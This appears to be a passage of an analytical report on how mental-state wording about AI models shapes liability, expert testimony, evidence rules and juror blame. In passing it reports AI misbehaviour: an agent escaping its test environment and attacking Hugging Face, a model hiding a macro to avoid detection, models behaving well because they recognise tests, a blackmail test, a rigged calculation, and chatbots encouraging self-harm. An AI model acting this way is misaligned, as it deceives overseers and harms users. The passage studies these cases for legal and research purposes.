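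Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 "knowingly" took actions that might be harmful illustrates the difficulty. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions *might* affect real systems. Being aware that something might happen is closer to recklessness than to knowledge. The 88% also doesn't show how likely the model thought such an effect was, since a model could mention a one-in-a-thousand risk in every answer.

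Evidence that a model never represented a danger would count against a finding of purpose, knowledge or recklessness, but not against a finding of negligence. A person can be negligent because the danger did not occur to them. Interpretability is therefore least useful for judging negligence, which matters most in ordinary accident cases, where a jury can compare what someone did with what a careful person would have done.

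Courts currently ask about the people behind a model and do not apply any of these grades to the model itself. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 case in the Singapore Court of Appeal, a fault on a currency exchange led ordinary trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they were void because one side had known of the mistake. No human had been watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software had known or believed up to the time of the trades, and found that he had not been aware of any mistake. That approach suits a program that does only what its programmer specified, but no programmer chose a language model's responses in this sense, so it is less clear whose knowledge a court should examine.

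The Taskforce takes a similar view of deceit, which means making a false statement without believing it and intending another person to rely on it. According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce suggests that a person is liable for an AI system's false statement only if they knew enough about what the system would state and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. Evidence that a model "knew" its answer was false, as when Opus 4.6 reported the rigged calculation, would not show that anyone at the company had this knowledge.

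The same problem arises in criminal cases. According to the Florida Attorney General, state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. For a crime that requires knowledge, the prosecutors would have to connect these conversations to what people at OpenAI knew. The sentence "ChatGPT knew what he was planning" could make jurors overlook that step, because it sounds as if somebody at the company had been told.

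### Companies that blamed the chatbot

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

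Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada had "in effect" suggested that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline, represented by an employee, had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and had not explained why. Many accounts attribute Rivers's phrase to the airline, including a BBC report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to forbid such defences. The committee found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this kind of defence, and its example of an attempt is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument.

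Comparing the chatbot to an employee was also a poor strategy, since employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work (vicarious liability). The Taskforce considers this rule inapplicable to AI tools because they are not people. But a court that did treat a chatbot like an employee would have another reason to hold the company liable. So even a judge who believed that a chatbot "decided" to mislead a customer would not necessarily excuse the company.

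Rivers called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not have to decide anything about the chatbot's mind to reach that finding.

In 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, considered a more developed version of the argument. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had told users that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither had completed the specialist training. A consumer association asked the court to order the company to stop making the claim. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously using statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. It added that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused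 the error.

This defence contains hardly any mental words. Aesthetify tried to distance itself from its chatbot by describing the chatbot as a calculation that no one controlled. Replacing "the chatbot decided" with "the output resulted from statistical probabilities" may therefore obscure people's role just as much.

The court rejected the defence because the company had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could set limits on its answers. After the complaint, the company's contractor stopped the false claims by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court treated the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with customers, and considered it irrelevant that nobody could trace how it had produced a particular answer. It also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, observing that many people trust a computer's answer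 more because they think machines err less often than humans.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that these two decisions may be part of a trend towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable (liable even without fault) for their chatbots' statements. This somewhat overstates *Moffatt*, where Rivers found the airline careless, though he needed little evidence. The Hamm court ordered the company to stop making false claims and to pay €260 in costs for a warning letter, so it did not have to decide who should compensate an injured person. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision.

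Companies don't always describe their systems as independent. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) discusses a German case in which Google's AI-generated summaries had falsely described two publishers as scams. Google argued that its system only conveyed what other people had written. The court held Google liable, partly because the system had invented claims that appeared in none of its sources. Boyd, a philosopher, accuses technology companies of treating their systems as mere conduits or as something like speakers, depending on which helps them.

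His example of the second strategy is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred her claims, relying largely on its users' right to receive speech. That argument doesn't require the chatbot to have any rights, though Boyd presents it as a claim that the chatbot should have the rights of a responsible speaker. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue in May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. This is narrower than Boyd's statement that chatbots don't produce speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how responsible the chatbot seemed.

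### Who acts in the complaints against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives an unofficial count of about 80 lawsuits against OpenAI by states and injured people.

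The eight suits are based on consumer protection law, so the states have to show that OpenAI misled or mistreated consumers, but don't have to show that ChatGPT had a mind. Yet the sentences describing the allegations present ChatGPT as doing much of the harm. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarises the lawsuits as alleging that ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves or others, and that chatbots pretend to be compassionate while "preying on the vulnerable". Other OpenAI models allegedly "lied to human users" and wrote themselves new instructions.

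The words for legal fault mostly describe the company. Idaho's complaint attributes "reckless behavior" to OpenAI and describes ChatGPT as having "uniquely dangerous features and content", language that could also describe a defective car. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing. The Arizona Attorney General likewise attributes deception to OpenAI in the headline of the state's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

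Other statements switch between the company and its AI as the subject. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, stated that "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans". In her next sentence, she said that OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe "while it's giving dangerous medical advice" and "pretending to be their fake friend", where "it" refers to ChatGPT. In an earlier letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general made the same switch when describing the Hugging Face incident. They wrote that OpenAI "allowed" an agent to operate without certain safeguards and "failed to confirm" that its test environment was secure, and then that "OpenAI's agent escaped".

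| Source | What OpenAI does | What the AI system does |
|---|---|---|
| Multistate letter, August 2026 | Allows the agent to run without safeguards, fails to check the environment | Escapes, exploits a vulnerability |
| Eight lawsuits, as Fortune reports them | Misleads the public, undermines safety | Coaches, encourages, pretends, lies |
| California's complaint, November 2026 | Knowingly develops models without adequate safeguards, ignores or misses warning signs | Launches a cyberattack |

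California's lawyers address the problem most directly. They first write that agents "launched a cyberattack", then call it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". They also criticise OpenAI's statements and press reports for evoking "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". "Rogue" implies that a system chose to escape its owner's control, which would support the argument that the chain of causation was broken. "OpenAI's attack" could instead suggest that the company ordered the attack, but the complaint alleges only that OpenAI created the conditions for it and missed the signs.

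Fausey and Boroditsky's results suggest that readers will blame whoever is the subject of an active verb. A state that makes ChatGPT the subject of its sentences might therefore shift some of the blame to a product that can't pay. But "ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves" describes the danger more vividly than "OpenAI released a product whose responses included encouragement of suicide", and a vivid description may make jurors angrier at the company. None of the experiments on AI descriptions has compared these sentences. They suggest only that the effect on blame may depend on whether jurors divide a fixed total of blame or judge the company on its own.

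The states also object to ChatGPT's human-like behaviour. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to "simulate human compassion" so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. This wording implies that a person is involved, since somebody has to design the simulation. "Pretending" is less precise, because someone who pretends normally knows the truth.

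According to Xinhua, some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a court granted that request, it would need evidence about how models are likely to behave. Interpretability findings could be part of that evidence, and a judge would then have to decide whether a phrase such as "the model wants to help" describes something that was measured or only expresses a hope.

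### When a model "learns"

Two copyright rulings from June 2025 show how a mental word can influence a judge's reasoning. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued companies for training language models on their books without permission. The companies relied on *fair use*, which allows some unlicensed copying. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the originals.

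In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared Anthropic's models to a reader who wants to become a writer. The authors suing Anthropic feared the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing works. He gave the fear no weight because copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

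Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the analogy "inapt". He argued that teaching children to write is not remotely like building a product that lets one person quickly generate countless competing works. He accepted that a model might learn in some sense, but said that comparing it with a child leaves out the scale and speed of the model's output, which determine how badly it could harm the market.

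Both judges nevertheless ruled that the training at issue was fair use. (Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.) Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm, and he indicated that others with better evidence could win. Under Alsup's reasoning, such evidence would not help them. The analogy with learning therefore did not change who won on training in 2025, but it could in a later case. Boyd writes that courts have rejected the comparison with human learning, which is true of Chhabria but not of Alsup.

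In the articles Hindennach and colleagues studied, "learns" was mostly a harmless technical term. Here it became part of an argument that what is lawful for a person should be lawful for a company training a model. Lawyers can do this with any word that has both an ordinary and a technical meaning, including "knows".

### Statutes that mention autonomy, personhood and deception

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

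The committee's analysis of the bill supports this rule with the report about Air Canada and a law journal article warning against letting companies avoid liability by blaming AI. It relies on no experiment about how people assign blame. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*, the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it would affect.

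The final version of AB 316 allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". Shill & Co. can't argue that the fertiliser model acted autonomously, but it can argue that the developer was more at fault. The bill therefore does not prevent the shift of responsibility from user to creator that Epstein and colleagues found.

Mental words can also return when the parties argue about whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer might argue that its model "knew it was being tested" and behaved well until release, so nobody could have predicted the harm. The plaintiff could answer that the developer's own research had shown that models sometimes recognise tests, so the developer should not have relied on them. Both sides would be arguing about the model's awareness, even though neither could claim that the model was legally responsible.

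The section defines AI in near-mental words, as a machine that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and can "infer" from its input what output to produce. Having objectives and drawing inferences would count towards blame under the Path Model, but here they only identify which machines the rule covers. Legislators can evidently use such words without making the machine responsible, as long as they also specify who is responsible.

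Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah passed a law with a similar list in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" for the purposes of state law. Laws like these confirm the existing legal position, but they can't settle whether a model feels anything and don't stop jurors from blaming it.

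California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives a mental word more direct legal consequences. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. One kind occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

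The law refers to deceptive *techniques*, which favours a reading based on behaviour. A false log entry that hides an action from a monitor would then count as deceptive, whatever the model's activations contained. If deception instead requires a private representation of the truth, as *Lessons from a Chimp* suggests, a developer might need interpretability evidence to know whether it must report. The behavioural reading seems more practical, because under the other a developer could avoid reporting by never looking inside its model.

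The law's definition of catastrophic risk avoids the problem differently. It includes certain large-scale harms caused by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would have committed murder, assault, extortion or theft. This let the legislators refer to extortion without deciding whether a model can intend it. But extortion by a human requires intent, and the definition doesn't specify whether to imagine a human who has that intent or one who merely sends the same message.

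Under these provisions, a company may have a reason to prefer mechanistic language. Suppose a developer finds that its model concealed a serious security breach, and describes this internally as "an inaccurate status message associated with monitoring-related features". An employee deciding whether to report the incident might not recognise it as deception. If the company later says publicly that the model was "thinking about how to avoid detection", as Anthropic wrote about Claude Mythos Preview's hidden macro, the state will want to know why the company did not report the incident.

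## Writing findings for courts and legislatures

Suppose a coding model deletes a customer's files and the customer sues the developer. The developer points out that the model passed its safety tests. The customer's lawyer replies that passing proved little because the model recognised the tests. To support this, she calls an expert who has obtained the same 26% figure as Anthropic did on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The expert's wording could affect whether jurors blame the developer for trusting the tests or the model for fooling the developer.

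### One finding in three versions

The expert could use mental words:

> On 26% of the coding problems, the model was aware that this was a test, and it almost never said so.

A juror who hears this will see at once why the finding matters, since good behaviour during a recognised test is weak evidence about behaviour afterwards. But the sentence doesn't explain how researchers measured awareness. They counted a problem if even one of 50 explanations was flagged, and 50 explanations cover only part of an answer. Without knowing this, the juror will probably imagine a model that was aware throughout 26% of the problems and unaware throughout the rest. "Almost never said so" is accurate, but it hints at concealment, though a model that recognises a familiar problem format has no particular reason to mention it.

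The same finding in mechanistic words is longer:

> For each coding problem, researchers recorded the model's activations, which are lists of numbers, at 50 points in its answer. One AI system turned each list into a short text, and another searched the texts for statements that the task was a test. It found at least one such statement for 26% of the problems.

This juror learns what the researchers did, and can see that getting from the activations to the percentage took two more AI systems. But the juror isn't told why the result matters, and may think it is a fact about some texts and not about the model. That would be too dismissive, because steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measure. The wording is also slightly inaccurate, because the grading system looked for signs that the model *recognised* a test rather than descriptions of the task's format. The researchers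 defined the measurement in mental words, so an expert can't remove them all without changing the finding.

The expert could also keep the mental word and define it:

> The model showed "measured test awareness" on 26% of the coding problems, meaning that researchers turned its internal activity at 50 points into text and at least one of those texts indicated that it had recognised a test. These texts can be wrong. The method flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations, but also two of 50 coding sessions in which nobody was testing the model. The result does not show that the model behaved differently because of the test.

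This version gives the juror the point, the measurement and the main limits together, but it is four times as long as the version in mental words. Jurors may still remember only "test awareness".

The 26% figure in all three versions may also be the wrong one to use. It comes from SWE-bench Verified, which measures coding ability. In a different test, of whether Claude takes destructive actions such as deleting important files, Anthropic reports signs of awareness 16% of the time. That test is closer to the facts of this lawsuit, and an expert who chose 26% because it sounded worse would mislead the jury whichever verb the expert used.

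### How well the proposed remedies work

Researchers and policy writers have suggested several ways to stop readers from drawing the wrong conclusions. Experiments cover only some of them.

| Remedy | Tested or argued for | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Replace mental verbs | Tested on descriptions of AI | Less perceived awareness, no clear change in responsibility or trust |
| Define mental verbs by their measurement | Argued for | None of the AI wording experiments gave readers definitions |
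| Name the people who built and deployed the system | Partly tested, without a comparison group | Readers hold them more responsible than the system |
| State error rates and alternative explanations | Partly tested, on forensic testimony | Mild hedges do little, but admitting that a question is open can change verdicts |
| Teach readers how the system works | Tested with a short video | No less perceived mind, slightly better detection of bad answers |

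Hindennach and colleagues recommend phrasing explanations so that they attribute less of a mind to AI systems. In their experiment, people who read an explanation in mental terms rated the system's awareness about 0.6 standard deviations higher than people who read a mechanistic one, so such phrasing probably makes a system seem less aware. But the two groups' first ratings of the system's responsibility differed by only about 0.2 standard deviations, well within the uncertainty. Hou and colleagues found that vocabulary had almost no effect on judgments of responsibility, and Inie and colleagues found almost no effect on trust. An expert witness who avoids the word "aware" may therefore make a model seem less aware to jurors without changing their verdict.

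The argument for definitions is that they let a writer keep a short, vivid word while limiting what it can mean. Discouragingly, quotation marks around "knew" made almost no difference to Stuart and Kneer's participants. But a definition is harder to overlook than punctuation, and a lawyer can ask the expert to repeat it.

Hindennach and colleagues also want explanations to make human responsibility clear. Participants who had received no explanation of the farming system first rated its responsibility, then read that the experts behind it knew about the pollution. They rated those experts 1.44 standard deviations more responsible than they had first rated the system (interval 0.94 to 1.95), which is one of the study's firmest results. It is less clear whether naming people also lowers the system's rating, because every participant learned about the experts, and some people change a rating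 simply because they are asked for it twice. The sentence naming the experts also said they knew about the harm, which an expert witness can't say unless someone has proved it. "The company's engineers trained and tested the model" is safer, but may have a smaller effect.

Error rates are harder to state for the 26% figure than for a blood test. The grading system's close agreement with human graders concerns what the explanations meant, not whether they were true. The best available estimate of false alarms is the 4% rate from the 50 internal coding sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. If *p* is the share of problems flagged, *f* is the false-alarm rate and the method misses nothing, the true share is

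(*p* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

With *p* at 26%, a false-alarm rate of 4% gives a true share of about 23%, and a rate of 14% gives about 14%. The method certainly misses some cases too, but nobody can count them because there is no independent record of when a model recognises a test. An honest expert would give the range for false alarms and say that the number of misses is unknown.

If jurors respond as they did in the firearms study by Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, the expert should state in a separate sentence that "the method cannot determine whether the model believed this was a test." This is likely to do more good than adding "may" and "appears to" to the other sentences. The expert should then give the alternative explanation that some of the flagged texts may describe only the format of a well-known benchmark.

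Chen and colleagues' five-minute teaching video had only one benefit. Its viewers more often noticed when an answer contradicted itself, which would be useful when an expert's summary doesn't fit the data. A trial allows more time for teaching, but each side will pay for its own teacher.

### What mechanistic wording costs

Mechanistic wording can be harder to follow, as Guidi and colleagues' technical text was. Some readers may also not realise that it describes an AI system, as happened with some of Inie and colleagues' participants.

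Avoiding mental words can make a danger sound minor. In the blackmail test, Anthropic found explanations of the model's activations such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" in cases where the model had not expressed any suspicion in writing. A legislator who wants to make such tests a condition of release needs to know that the model may behave well because it recognises the test. "Texts derived from activations contained statements about tests" is unlikely to convey that to anyone who doesn't already know it. Anthropic defends its psychological vocabulary on the grounds that people who avoid it will overlook real effects on behaviour, and this argument applies to legislators as much as to researchers.

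The neutral tone of a mechanistic report may also favour a defendant company. "The output resulted in the deletion of the files" identifies no culprit, much like "the candle toppled" or Aesthetify's defence of its chatbot.

The experiments give this worry mixed support. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants blamed the user less when the AI system had two components instead of one. But in the study by Hindennach and colleagues, readers of the mechanistic explanation rated the human experts furthest above the system. Mechanistic wording may therefore hurt a company, at least when somebody else has told the jurors what its people knew.

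Much of the problem comes from grammar, which an expert can fix without using mental words. For example, the sentence "The company gave the model permission to delete files, and the model's next command deleted them" describes the model in purely mechanistic terms and makes clear that the company set the permissions.

### Human verbs in statutes and contracts

*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that legislators should avoid human verbs for AI systems. When a law refers to a system that "makes a decision", readers may lose sight of the people who chose its data, objectives and thresholds, and of the institution that acted on its output. The commentary recommends verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems, reserving "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material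 effects. It would replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement that a particular contractor runs a face-matching algorithm with defined thresholds, trained by a particular developer on specified data.

The argument for avoiding mental words is strongest for procurement. A buyer can't test whether a system can "see an apple" unless the contract specifies the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerated error. Specifying these would be good practice even if mental words had no effect on anyone's judgment.

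The claim about accountability depends on how readers respond, and the wording experiments give it little support. Judges also apply the duties a statute sets out rather than the impression its wording leaves. California's AB 316, for example, describes AI in near-mental words but clearly states who cannot use its autonomy as a defence. Brookings expects precise language to improve outcomes only "at the margin". Its recommendation to name the developer, deployer and operator probably matters more than its advice on verbs, because a regulator can enforce a duty only against an identified party.

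Operational verbs work well for systems that do a task somebody specified, such as a face-matching program built to score pairs of photographs. But laws on advanced AI models also have to cover behaviour that nobody specified, and much of that has no short mechanical name. The "deceptive techniques" in California's SB 53 are an example. The phrase "inaccurate output" would have been too broad, because it would have covered every faulty log entry.

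Deception differs from error in when the falsehood appears. A drafter could define deception as false output that becomes more likely when it would prevent the developer from intervening. This definition contains no mental words, and researchers could test a model against it by varying whether anyone is monitoring the model. But a law that refers to the idea repeatedly will need a name for it, and "deception" is the obvious choice. The drafter can use that word as a label, give it a mechanical definition that controls its meaning, and state which company must report.

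### Rule 702 and the opinion that goes too far

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The party that calls the expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, the expert used reliable principles and methods, and the expert applied them reliably to the case.

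The last requirement changed in 2023. *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, as published by the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, shows both the old and new wording. The rule used to require that the expert had "reliably applied" the methods, and it now requires that the expert's *opinion* reflect a reliable application of them. Suppose an expert runs a probe, finds that a model's activations carry information about pollution, and testifies that "the model knew". Even if the probe is reliable and the expert used it correctly, that opinion claims more than a probe can establish. A judge could admit the probe's result and exclude the statement that the model knew.

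Overstated forensic testimony was one reason for the amendment. Capra (2024), the reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, recalls that a report by the President's science advisers convinced him that something had to be done. According to committee background in Open Casebook, a subcommittee advised against a separate, detailed rule for forensic evidence, partly because scientists disagreed about what to require. It was more interested in curbing claims that an expert's method cannot support, such as a "zero error rate." An article on JD Supra quotes the resulting committee note, which advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective and could therefore be wrong. Anthropic's researchers rely heavily on judgment when they read explanations of activations for recurring themes, so an unqualified claim that "the model was aware" is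 open to the same objection.

No federal rule specifically prevents an expert from attributing knowledge to a model. Rule 704(b) bars experts in criminal cases from stating whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires, but a model is never the defendant. The federal rules also do not bind state courts, where the eight attorneys general filed their suits against OpenAI, although many states have similar rules.

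### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, so it is less clear what happens when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

Interpretability could raise a version of this problem. The explanations that Anthropic's method produces are themselves AI output, written in plain English. An employee who doesn't know how the method works could read one aloud to a jury, and it would sound like a transcript of the model's thoughts.

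Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close the gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. A year later, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee had rewritten the draft but would not propose it for the time being. The new version would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances.

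Under the note to the draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown its method to be reliable. The party could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. Such studies are hard to run for interpretability methods because researchers have no known correct answers against which to check claims about what a model believes.

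Researchers can come close to knowing the right answer about a model by training it to have a hidden motivation. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which then put chocolate in every recipe and behaved oddly in dozens of other ways. An auditor tried to work out the motivation without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools, so the explanations clearly contain information about the model. But a judge looking for a low error rate would not find one here, because the experiment measured how often a whole investigation succeeded, not how often a single explanation was right.

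Furman's draft note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. Such a warning would address excessive trust in machines, but it would not help jurors interpret the word "aware".

The rule's drafters have also had trouble with words normally used for people. Most commentators considered the term "machine-generated" evidence too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions". Normally people draw conclusions, but the word helps to identify what worries the committee, which is output that resembles an expert's opinion. The revised draft uses the term "artificial intelligence" and defines it as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for "human-defined objectives". Brookings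 would object to saying that a system makes decisions, but would approve of saying that humans define its objectives.

Bellin would solve the problem by extending the rule against hearsay, which generally prevents witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. The law would then treat a chatbot like a person for one narrow purpose, without anyone having to decide whether it has a mind. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

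Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The committee postponed the federal rule for further study, so Bellin's statement that it "did not survive its public comment period" is slightly too strong. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

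People disagree about how urgent the problem of AI evidence offered without an expert is. In a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reports finding no case by January 2026 in which a party had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence without expert testimony is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. They could both be right, because "AI evidence" also includes older tools such as facial recognition. For now, an interpretability expert in federal court has to satisfy Rule 702, and the expert, the lawyers and the judge largely decide how the findings are worded.

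### Standard wording from forensic science

Forensic science already has a model for standard wording, the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports*. Its documents govern how the department's own examiners may state their results, with separate documents for fields such as DNA, fingerprints, firearms and glass. The department proposed the first drafts after a scandal over hair evidence. Analysts had given testimony with no scientific validity, and courts had overturned several wrongful convictions (danielleef, 2016, *Language Matters*).

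Until August 2020, the title of one of the firearms documents included the term "pattern match". Its successor's title uses "pattern examination", which doesn't assume the result. The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for Forensic Document Examination* (2021), which covers handwriting, has one section for conclusions and another for qualifications and limitations. The closest parallel to interpretability is the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for Forensic Autosomal DNA Examinations* (2022), because it applies to examiners who rely on software to interpret DNA samples.

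None of these documents covers findings about AI models. One that did could tie each phrase to the least evidence that would justify it. For the fertiliser model, it might look like this:

| What the expert may say | Evidence required | What the expert must add |
|---|---|---|
| The model's activations carry information about pollution | A probe succeeds on new texts | The model may not use this information |
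| Information about pollution affects the model's choice | Steering changes the choice | How often it changed, and in which settings |
| The model represented pollution as a likely result of its choice | A representation of that likelihood, present at the time, that affects the choice | The error rate and the main alternative explanation |
| The model knew that its choice would pollute the water | The same, with the likelihood close to certain | "Knew" refers to this measurement and does not imply fault |

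The last row would rarely apply today, and an expert might reasonably prefer never to use it. But if a standard banned "knew", lawyers would supply the word themselves, without a definition.

Standard wording also has critics. Cole (2018), in *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making*, accused the department of ignoring scientific best practice when it released eight of the documents. If a standard phrase is wrong, every examiner who uses it repeats the error, and the repetition may make it look established. Deciding who should write the standard would be even harder for AI reports, because many of the best-qualified people work for companies that might be defendants. The department's documents also apply only to its own examiners, so an opposing expert is free to ignore them.

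Standard wording may not affect verdicts either, because the mock jurors in the firearms study responded so little to recommended phrases. But it would make testimony more accurate and give a cross-examining lawyer a list of things to ask about.

### The missing experiment

The experiments on AI wording do not show whether such wording would change a verdict. A better experiment would start with a case summary that gives all participants the same facts about the deleted files, including who built, tested and deployed the model. They would then read an expert's testimony about the same measurement. The testimony would use either mental or mechanistic words, and would either name the company and its engineers or leave them out, which makes four versions. Because the summary has already identified the company, naming it again would add emphasis but no new information.

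Participants would rate each party's blame on its own scale and also divide 100% of the fault among the parties a court could hold liable. Half would do these tasks in the opposite order, in case one answer influences the other. Separate questions would measure whether they saw the model as having memory and goals, whether they saw it as having a conscience, and whether they understood the measurement. If mental words raise the model's blame but change neither the company's blame rating nor its share of the fault, they have not helped the company.

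The power formula determines how many people this would take. With two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the number needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group. An effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the sample. The smaller effect is still worth looking for. On the 100-point scale in Petersen and Almor's study, 0.1 would be three or four points, enough to push a plaintiff who is near the 50% mark over it.

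Each wording appears in two of the four versions, so the experiment could detect a wording effect of 0.2 with about 780 people in total. Testing whether naming the engineers removes that effect requires more people, because it means comparing the wording effect in two halves of the sample, and the difference between two effects is more uncertain than either effect. If mental words raise blame by 0.2 when the engineers aren't named and have no effect when they are, researchers would need about 780 people in each version, or more than 3,100 in total, to detect the difference. The same sample could detect an overall wording effect of 0.1.

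After giving their individual answers, participants would deliberate in groups of six, with everyone in a group reading the same version, and then answer again. People who have just argued with one another tend to give similar answers, so six jurors provide less information than six strangers. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the size of the group and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. If ρ is 0.2, the sample has to double, and an effect of 0.2 after deliberation requires about 130 juries per wording. If discussion brings jurors closer together and ρ rises to 0.5, it requires about 230. The answers from before the discussion don't have this problem, so even a study with too few juries could still measure the effect of the wording on individuals.

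Recruiting that many members of the public is feasible, since Hou and colleagues' sample was almost large enough for the simplest comparison. Judges would be harder to recruit. At the response rate in Thomaidou and Berryessa's study, researchers would have to send about 20,000 emails to get a sample of 780 judges.
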